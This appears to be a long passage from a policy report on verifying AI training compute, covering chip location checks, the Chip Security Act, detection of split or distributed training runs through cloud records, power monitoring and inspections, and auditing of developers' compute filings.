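Investigators currently rely on less systematic methods. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert. Such devices can track a few suspicious shipments but are no use for checking millions of registry entries.

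### Checking where a chip is

A registry entry is only a statement by the owner. Location verification would test it by measuring how quickly the chip answers a signal.

A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so the time sets a maximum distance. For an answer that takes 10 milliseconds:

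300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. The true distance is normally shorter, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route. A chip can delay its response to appear farther away than it is, but it can't appear nearer. A chip that responds to a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds therefore isn't in China. For a chip in Bangkok, the limit for ruling out China would have to be about 5 milliseconds, because the Chinese border is only about 800 kilometres away.

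*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, concludes that this method is much less precise than GPS but much harder to fake. It recommends combining the checks with a central chip registry, which would supply the address to test. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET compared the method with other kinds of satellite and network location, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video and by post. They judged only timed signals and in-person inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Tavenner reports that they still see serious limitations in the timed method and would keep inspections to follow up its leads.

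Location checks place a chip only within an area hundreds of kilometres wide, which is their most important limitation for a registry of training runs. They can confirm that Larkfield's chips are in the country where Larkfield declared them, but they can't show whether 23,000 chips form one cluster or sit in forty unconnected buildings, or whose model they are training.

### What exists and what Congress may require

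Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, already does part of this. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia has confirmed this but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. The software is a tool for customers, and a smuggler has no reason to use it.

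IAPS thinks that manufacturers could add timed location checks to chips through software alone, fairly cheaply and in the near future. The checks require a chip that already has a secret key its owner can't copy, since otherwise another machine could answer in its place. The H100 can already prove facts about itself from a protected area. A software update can't make a chip without such a key trustworthy, and it won't help with a smuggled chip if the new owner refuses to install it. Location checks would therefore work mainly for chips sold after the requirement begins.

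The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, says the vote was 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on covered chips that go abroad.

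The text leaves the choice of mechanism open. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and timed signals. If the department settled for company statements, the result would be another form of self-reporting. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) also criticises the deadlines as far too long and notes that the original version had shorter ones.

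The bill is not yet law. Its supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga offered a version for the House defence bill in June, and Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) reproduces a July report that the Senate defence bill would include it. Semafor reported White House opposition in August. In mid-November, it was still one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

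Even if it passes, the act will do little for a domestic registry because it covers only chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. It would not cover Larkfield's domestic cluster. Officials could still use the data to check whether a company that trains abroad has the chips it claims.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions. They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. His account is consistent with IAPS's findings and with Nvidia's earlier announcement of software that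 could indicate which country a chip is in.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, points out that trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law requires it, but oppose the deployment that would validate it. Phasing in the technology, starting with one new chip model, would address both sides' concerns better than waiting.

Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that compulsory location features would create new vulnerabilities in chips that American and allied systems rely on. The CAIS Action Fund replies that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, and that a location check adds little to this. The reply seems right for a check that only signs a number and returns it, but it would be much less convincing for a mechanism that lets somebody outside the data centre control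 the chip.

The CAIS Action Fund says that timed checks do not enable government surveillance, and a position accurate to several hundred kilometres does reveal very little. The chip registry is more sensitive, because a competitor could use a list of who owns how many chips to estimate what each company can train. Officials would have to protect it as carefully as the developers' own filings.

Another worry is that foreign buyers will choose suppliers who don't track their chips. Supporters answer that without location checks the US government must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. Evidence on China suggests that US terms matter less than either side assumes. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 did not appear to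 change China's push to make its own chips. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might react differently. Each buyer who switches to a manufacturer outside a chip registry makes that registry less complete.

Tech Policy Press published the criticism most relevant to a registry, which is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in a Singapore server might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. The article concludes that tracking is a mirage, but a better conclusion is that location data must be combined with other records, above all the cloud company's list of customers. Knowing that a chip is missing is still useful, but somebody has to follow up the lead, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau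 of Industry and Security as extremely short of resources.

### Chips that count their own work

More ambitious proposals would build the registry's rules into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews several designs for on-chip metering, in which a chip counts its own operations. In one, thousands of small security blocks each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner obtains a new licence. With 10,000 blocks of under 40,000 transistors each, the system would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip.

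If such a meter worked, officials could add up the readings instead of estimating a run's compute from chip-hours and utilisation. Larkfield could not report 9 × 10^25 FLOP if its chips had recorded 1.5 × 10^26. The total would still include experiments and customers' queries, so Larkfield would have to show which operations belonged to the run.

Nobody has a working prototype. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's firmware gives access to them. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and that it would take another four years for enough of these chips to come into use. If work had begun at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use by mid-2032 at the earliest, and perhaps not until the end of 2034.

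McKernon and colleagues wanted a registry that keeps records and has no power to refuse permission, but chips that stop working without a licence would give that power to whoever issues the licences. The licensing system would also be an attractive target for hackers, since anyone who gained control of it could shut down data centres around the world. A government that wants only a register could ask for chips that meter their use but don't need a licence to run.

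### What outsiders can see

Officials can check part of a cluster register without the owners' cooperation, because large sites are conspicuous. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes that frontier-scale data centres can't be hidden because they use too much electricity and are too big. Satellite pictures show the buildings, infrared images show their heat, and grid operators know how much power they draw.

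Larkfield's 23,000 H100s would draw about 29 megawatts, as much as roughly 24,000 American homes. A utility has to plan for a customer of that size, so the owner would have to request a connection before the first chip arrived. A registrar could check large new connections against the register and write to the owners of any unregistered site. In Europe, data centres of 500 kilowatts or more already have to file energy reports, which would cover sites with as few as about 400 H100s.

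These signs reveal a data centre but little about its purpose. A site running climate simulations or financial models can draw as much power as one training AI, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often other work would be mistaken for AI training based on power readings. It would be reasonable to use these signs to decide whom to ask, but not as evidence that a company had broken a rule.

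Satellite detection also stops working as sites get smaller. Training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, which nobody would notice on a satellite picture. MIRI's threshold of sixteen H100s corresponds to about 20 kilowatts, so a government that chose it would have to find clusters through sales records, location checks and informants.

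## Training runs split across accounts or small sites

Satellite pictures and grid records reveal large sites, so a developer who wants to hide a training run could split it into small pieces. This practice is called compute structuring, and it resembles splitting bank payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND calculation that training the language model BLOOM could in theory have been split into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

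Splitting a run doesn't reduce the developer's obligations. The European Commission counts all the compute that went into a model, and New York adds a developer's later training to the original run. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, divides a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP into twenty pieces, it still has to file. A registry of individual runs, like the one in the dropped US rule, would need to define training that continues from the same parameters, or merges into them, as one run. Regulators would then still need evidence that the pieces were connected.

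### Splitting in time, splitting in parallel, and disguise

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, sort the possibilities into three groups.

Larkfield could split its run in time, training the model partway on one cloud account and continuing on another. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and affordable method because the training hardly changes. This method leaves a series of large, consecutive jobs.

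Larkfield could also have several accounts or sites train the model in parallel. This makes the training less efficient, and the jobs have to exchange model updates while they run.

The remaining possibility is to disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation or a service that answers customers' questions. The disguise requires extra computing, and the cloud company still records how many chips the customer used and for how long.

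### What cloud companies' records can reveal

Seferis and Fist think cloud companies could detect all of this, given five assumptions.

| Assumption | How far it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run | Broadly true; five companies hold most of the world's AI compute |
| They can record each job's chips, hours and network traffic without reading the customer's code | Mostly true; they already collect most of this |
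| They know who their customers are | Partly; the general US rule is unfinished and the EU has none |
| They report large jobs to each other or to a central body | Hardly at all; this would need new rules |
| Developers want a new model within about 18 months | Probably; frontier runs typically take about 100 days |

Given the last assumption, Seferis and Fist aim to slow hidden runs rather than make them impossible. They count the method as a success if hiding stretches a run to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

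Seferis and Fist's method starts by sorting jobs. The cloud company treats a job as training if the customer declares it as such. For every other job, it checks the total operations, the operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. It classes a job that exceeds all three limits as training, and one that exceeds only one or two as possible training. Because small jobs can add up to a large run, the limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold of 10^26. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.

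The cloud company, or a regulator with data from several of them, then adds up each customer's possible training jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

The speed limit has to be low enough that a frontier run below it would take three or four years. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, that means:

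10^26 FLOP ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second

That is the full speed of about 1,070 H100s, so a customer running a larger job would trigger an inspection, even if it only ran a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed runs, and argue that few companies can afford frontier training anyway. But far more can afford 1,070 chips. The nine-month window that suits a know-your-customer rule would flag only customers with about 4,300 H100s or more, but it would miss a developer willing to train more slowly.

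This method still works when a customer splits a run over time, because the pieces add up to the same total. It also works when a customer disguises a job, since they can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training requires. But the method adds up jobs separately for each customer. If Larkfield used five accounts in the names of five companies, the total would be right only if identity checks had established that Larkfield controlled them all.

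*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) raises another objection, that the defence fails if customers can make training look like something else to the cloud company. This objection is strong against software that tries to recognise training by its pattern, but weaker against Seferis and Fist's crude limits, which flag any large job whatever it looks like. An inspector still has to find out what a flagged job was.

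Power readings could help with that, and they don't depend on the operator's honesty. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the regular rhythm that training gives to a data centre's power draw. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs that an operator had declared as answering users' queries, with a 1% false alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked. Its strongest form hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs.

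In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. At those rates, a developer who disguised a run that needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP would use between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and would have to make a filing in California that the undisguised run would not have required. These rates are provisional because nobody has yet tried the method on a real frontier run.

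Seferis and Fist wrote that their method would fail if the pieces of a parallel run could train with almost no exchange of data, because nothing in the traffic would link them. Researchers had trained parts of a model separately and joined them at the end, but only at a scale far below the frontier. Seferis and Fist expected ordinary distributed training to remain detectable, because even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a frontier run moving a lot of data at regular intervals.

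### How distributed training cuts the traffic

In ordinary training, the chips combine their updates to the model after every step. The combined update is about as large as the model, so the chips normally need very fast links and sit in one building.

In distributed training, each site has its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. Each site trains alone for many steps, then sends the others only the overall change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, update their copies and repeat the process. Exchanging changes every 30 steps instead of every step cuts traffic about thirtyfold. The sites can cut it further by sending only the largest changes, in rounded form, and saving the rest for the next exchange.

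The method grew out of federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on people's own devices. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average is then worse than a single copy trained on all the text. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), which studies the leading method, describes this loss of quality as a tradeoff for the reduced traffic.

Most interest in splitting training runs across sites is unrelated to evasion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes companies that train across several of their own data centres, mainly because no single site can get enough electricity, from volunteers who pool their chips over the internet. OpenAI and Google have already trained models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across several data centres. The designers of a register of clusters therefore can't assume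 that each run takes place in one building. If the register required entries only for sites above 4,300 H100s, Larkfield could spread its 23,000 chips evenly across six buildings and register none of them. Counting all the chips a company controls, across all sites, would close that gap.

The largest published run over the ordinary internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the parameter method. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain-based system scored and rewarded each contribution. Participants exchanged updates once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than sharing full updates at every step would have required. Seferis and Fist thought the traffic would still be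 easy to see after a thousandfold cut, but this cut was well past that.

Covenant-72B performed respectably, scoring 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Earlier models trained over the internet did far worse on MMLU. The best known, INTELLECT-1, scored 32.7%, though it was much smaller. The comparison with Llama 2 somewhat favours Covenant-72B, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data has improved since. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Their run was also well below the legal thresholds, at about a twentieth of the EU's and a two-hundredth of California's.

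Volunteer projects raise a further problem because a registry needs somebody to file. Covenant AI organised Covenant-72B and published the model, so it could have filed. If a network had no organiser, the registrar would have nobody to contact, though Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised.

### What a hidden run would cost

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how far someone could get with these methods while breaking MIRI's draft treaty. In the simulation, each site has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second and at most 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unregistered. The run can last up to two years.

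The table gives five of the runs. The sizes in the first column allow for the efficiency lost by splitting the work. The raw operations are the number the chips would perform, calculated by dividing Rahman's figures by the efficiency he reports. The last column gives the compute a normal developer would need to train an equally good model in one data centre.

| Size of run | Cost of hardware | Sites | Raw operations | Well-used compute |
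|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty's limit) | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | $31 million | 34 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | $91 million | 101 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | $441 million | 625 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (California and New York) | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

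Rahman concludes that a developer could get round the draft treaty, the EU's act and California's law with unmonitored hardware worth $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion respectively. The first two figures are low enough to worry about. Getting round California's law this way is much less alarming than it sounds, because the resulting model would only match one trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of well-used compute, which is what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 in 2023. The developer would have to buy the equivalent of 75,000 H100s, more than three times what Larkfield needs for a run at the same threshold in one place. Better methods would make the model stronger than GPT-4, but they would help an honest developer too. At Grok 4's rate, the same well-used compute in a normal data centre costs about $20 million, although that isn't the price of buying the chips outright.

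Averaging many copies of a model wastes the most compute, between 10% and 85% in most of Rahman's runs. Drift between exchanges wastes another 2% to 10%, and compression about 1%. Each site's limited memory also restricts the size of the model, which wastes compute because more training does little for a small model beyond a certain point. A developer with one big cluster would have trained a larger model instead.

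A law that counts raw operations would catch these runs sooner than Rahman's figures suggest. The hardware and parameter methods both give raw operations. In the table, these pass 10^26 between the $91 million and $441 million runs. If they rise in proportion to the hardware, as they do between the $31 million and $91 million runs, they reach 10^26 at about 124 sites and $112 million. The developer would then owe California a filing for a model equivalent to one trained efficiently with less than 10^25 FLOP. Officials who judged the model's abilities by the declared figure would overestimate its effective compute more than tenfold.

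Rahman acknowledges that the estimates extrapolate beyond the evidence. The main efficiency figures come from experiments on models of up to 16 billion parameters with up to 16 copies, and the simulator extends them 10 to 300 times in model size and up to 250 times in the number of copies. Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman first built the simulator, matched or beat its predictions, but it used a hundredth of the compute of the runs that matter. Rahman also assumes that the developer can find tens of trillions of tokens of good text without repeating any. He considers the finding that distributed training can cross the legal thresholds robust, but the exact figures above 10^26 very uncertain.

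The two-year run is the assumption most generous to an evader when applied to a registry today. It comes from Epoch AI's formula for the longest run worth starting, with progress slowed to the pace Rahman expects under a treaty that restricts AI. At the current pace, Rahman's version of the formula gives four and a half months, and Epoch AI's own estimate is nine months. Finishing in nine months would take about 2.7 times as much hardware, and finishing in four and a half would take more than five times as much, before counting the extra losses from using more sites.

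Faster connections lower the cost. Rahman estimates that a gigabit connection at each site cuts the cost of the 10^25 run from $31 million to $13 million. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, changed how the simulator calculates the loss from averaging copies and reran it with gigabit connections. A 10^26 run then needed 298 sites, compared with 4,706 in Rahman's version. At Rahman's price per site, that is about $240 million instead of $3.8 billion. This sixteenfold gap between two versions of one simulator is a good reason not to base policy on any single figure from it.

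### Limiting memory as well as speed

Rahman's main proposal is to register clusters by their memory as well as their speed. Each site normally has to hold a complete copy of the model while it trains, so a site with more memory can train a larger model and waste less compute. MIRI's original definition of a cluster was based only on speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site using them could stay under the speed limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s.

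The new limit is 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. According to Rahman, this cuts the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the change a month before Rahman's paper and reported that it nearly doubled the cost. Rahman's lower figure is the better one to use because it is for a stated size of run.

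In Parshall's rerun, with gigabit connections, the memory limit raises the number of sites needed from 13 to 15 for a run of 10^25 operations, from 131 to 298 for 10^26, and from about 1,300 to about 34,000 for 10^27. This suggests that the limit would do little to protect the EU's threshold but would make the largest hidden runs impractical.

Few honest users would notice the change. Rahman calculates that research workstations and a standard eight-chip H100 server have at most half the limit, but also writes that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which doesn't fit the proposed figure. Newer servers will often exceed the speed limit anyway. Parshall estimates that a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips equals about 18 H100s. Covenant-72B's organisers expected every participant to have at least eight B200s, so each participant would have had to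 register under the draft treaty. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, therefore used bigger sites than Rahman's simulation allows.

A registry that only records runs above 10^26 operations does not need limits this low. They would guard only against a developer willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an inferior model to avoid registering. They could be justified if the law banned the training altogether, because developers would then have no legal way to do it.

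### Rahman's ranking of countermeasures

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against companies and other private groups, how well they would work against governments, and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
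| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry works best against split runs because splitting wastes compute, so the evader has to acquire more chips than an honest developer would. But Rahman notes that a distributed run can mix registered chips with ones sold before the registry opened. Whistleblowers are also useful because a network of hundreds of sites needs many more people to install and repair it than one data centre does.

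Traffic monitoring is rated poorly because sites can train a model together while exchanging little data. Rahman calculates that a site could take part in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits a second of traffic, while the average American household connection downloads at 310. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an outsider could see only how much data moves and where it goes. A cloud company would see the traffic on its own meters, since 40 megabits a second adds up to about 430 gigabytes a day, and could compare it with what the chips are doing. Seferis and Fist's method is therefore of some use inside a cloud company but of very little use for sites in private buildings.

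Caps on internet speed would slow an evader down, but only if a government imposed them on nearly everyone, which Rahman considers politically unacceptable.

Short-notice inspections have a precedent in arms control. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia each inspected the other's facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022 under their nuclear treaty. One discovered site could yield evidence about the rest of the network. But with the newest training methods, a run can continue after losing a few sites, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

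Investigators could also look for chip purchases. They could hardly miss a private company buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and Rahman considers this one of the strongest ways to catch the larger runs. The 10^25 run would be harder to catch this way because its 34 sites hold the equivalent of only about 540 H100s. Hao Global alone sent 1,776 H100s to buyers abroad before prosecutors caught it.

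### Looking for small sites through the electricity grid

Inspectors may be able to find small training sites from electricity meter data. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, calculates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American homes. A private house would therefore be impractical, and a site on business premises would stand out because most businesses use much less power at night. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as steady as a training site's would be.

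Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. This method finds stolen electricity, so it would miss a developer who pays the bill, although the site's consumption would show up on its own meter.

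Some sites would share the meter of a much larger business and would not stand out. For these, Parshall works out how many random visits inspectors would need. If a run uses S sites hidden among N possible premises and inspectors visit k of them, then:

Chance of missing every site ≈ (1 − k ÷ N)^S

Parshall counts about 235,000 premises in the United States that could contain such a site. If 131 of them did, inspectors would need about 5,300 visits over two years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is fewer than 2,700 visits a year, compared with about 30,000 by the US workplace safety agency.

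Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer sites. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same 95% chance of finding one. So random inspection suits the American state thresholds much better than Europe's.

These figures optimistically assume that inspectors know how large the sites are and recognise every one they visit. Inspectors who didn't know the size would need about 6,700 visits a year for a run of 10^26. If each visit had a 50% chance of success, the number of visits would double, and Parshall estimates that a basic screening of meter data would miss enough sites to double it again. A registrar would also need legal authority to enter business premises at random and to obtain customers' meter readings. Sacramento's electricity utility gave police lists of customers with high consumption, and the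 Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued.

A registrar is unlikely to get such powers just to enforce a filing duty. But the method would help narrow the search after a tip that names a company or district.

### Whether anyone can govern computing

Mueller (2024), of the Georgia Institute of Technology, would regard all this as proof that the project is misconceived. His *Rethinking AI Governance* argues that AI is the latest use of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, rather than a separate technology. Governing AI would therefore mean governing nearly all computing, including chip production, cloud services, software and the internet. He thinks proposals to do this are either unworkable or would dangerously concentrate power. His *Its just distributed computing* argues that large machine-learning applications have existed since the rise of the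 internet and raised the same policy concerns then.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position and says supporters of regulation must answer it directly. It adds that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs.

The usual answer is that frontier training, unlike computing in general, is hard to hide. An article in Lawfare argues that it takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can buy or use without attracting attention. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* adds that officials can count chips and deny them to particular buyers, and that very few companies make them. Kryś and colleagues accept that low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but say that training still needs just as many. They expect the largest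 companies to stay ahead because those companies can adopt any improvement in distributed training too.

This answer works for a registry with a high threshold. A hidden run of 10^26 would need thousands of advanced chips even on Parshall's figures, so the registry only needs to count who holds that many, without controlling computing in general. Mueller's objection is stronger at lower thresholds. At 10^25, an evader needs a few hundred chips and about $31 million, or $13 million with faster connections. To be sure of finding such evaders, a government would have to watch a large number of ordinary businesses, so setting the threshold that low would lead to much of what Mueller warns against.

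## Checking filings and penalising false or missing ones

A registrar has to check whether the filings it receives are accurate and look for developers who filed nothing. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26. In Europe, the registrar can start with the technical documentation that developers already have to keep, which must state the model's training compute and its known or estimated energy consumption.

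### Comparing figures that should agree

Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator compare a developer's hardware estimate with its parameter estimate and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. If the gap is between twofold and tenfold, the regulator could ask for the numbers behind each estimate.

The two estimates for each of the 23 models behind their counting rules differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which gives a rough idea of how often this would raise a false alarm. If all such gaps have the same average and spread and follow a log-normal distribution (a common skewed pattern for ratios), about 16% of honest filers would have estimates more than twofold apart, about 3% more than threefold and practically none more than tenfold. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of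 2027, so questioning every developer with a gap of more than twofold would mean about five conversations.

The comparison would not catch Larkfield. Its true figure is only 1.7 times the one it reported, so even if it falsified one estimate and left the other alone, the gap would look like one in an honest filing. Larkfield could also lower both estimates, because both come from its own records. Erben and colleagues accept that the method cannot detect outright fraud.

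Electricity use is easier for an outsider to confirm. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, Larkfield's actual run would consume about 93 gigawatt-hours, compared with 56 for the run it reported. The unexplained 37 gigawatt-hours would power 23,000 H100s for 53 days. Erben and colleagues suggest using energy use to estimate chip-hours, and chip-hours to estimate FLOP. A developer's own energy figure is no more trustworthy than the rest of its filing, but a utility's meter readings come from a company with no stake in the result.

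For rented chips, the cloud company's bills can serve the same purpose. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need other governments' help to get these records. They suggest that developers could volunteer the records as proof of compliance. An honest developer just below the threshold would have good reason to do so.

But meter readings and bills cover everything the chips did, so Larkfield could say the extra electricity went to experiments or answering customers' questions. Nearly every developer would have such a surplus, so a surplus alone would not show that Larkfield had hidden a run.

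### Auditing what the chips were doing

Testing Larkfield's explanation requires a record of the other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log each job's chip-hours, chip type, time and owner, plus details such as the model and data involved. Each company would sort its jobs into categories, such as serving customers or research that makes models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, but a registrar could use the same log to add up the chip-hours spent training each model.

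Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to game it. They worry particularly that companies could use compute outside their own systems or misclassify research, neither of which requires an explicit lie. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see went where the company claims and that no other compute is hidden from them. Dean and Larsen think that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even when a company is trying to cheat.

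That would be precise enough for a rule on how companies divide their compute, but it is imprecise for a registry. If the 6% applies to a company's total compute, a company with 125,000 H100s could hide the work of 7,500. At Grok 4's rate per chip, those 7,500 would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in nine months. Larkfield has only 23,000 chips, and 6% of them could do about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

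Random samples would help. Dean and Larsen would have each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If Larkfield had put a training run in that category and the run used 10% of the category's compute, the chance of its appearing in one sample would be:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

A run that used only 1% would appear in 26% of samples. If it lasted 13 weeks, it would have an 84% chance of appearing in at least one of the six disclosures published in that time. The auditor would still have to check the company's description of each project.

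Sensors could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, while it was idle, training or answering queries. Software that had learned only from recordings of permitted work (being idle or answering queries) flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

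The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if alarms continued at that pace and each of Larkfield's 23,000 chips had its own sensor, officials would receive about 2,600 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of chips that stayed in alarm for days. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator trains a model while investigators are making that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Sensors also can't check runs that ended before they were installed.

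### Looking for runs that nobody declared

If Larkfield files nothing but sells its model, the model's abilities may reveal the unreported training run. Erben and colleagues suggest using scaling laws in reverse to estimate compute from test scores, for instance in spot checks of models that are supposedly far below the threshold.

They give no false-alarm rate, but improvements in training methods would cause many false alarms. If officials compared a new model with models a year older, an honestly reported run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could appear to have used anywhere from 5.4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates of yearly improvement is right. As with distilled models, a high score therefore justifies questioning the developer but not accusing it. Officials also can't test models they don't know exist, which rules out most models kept in-house.

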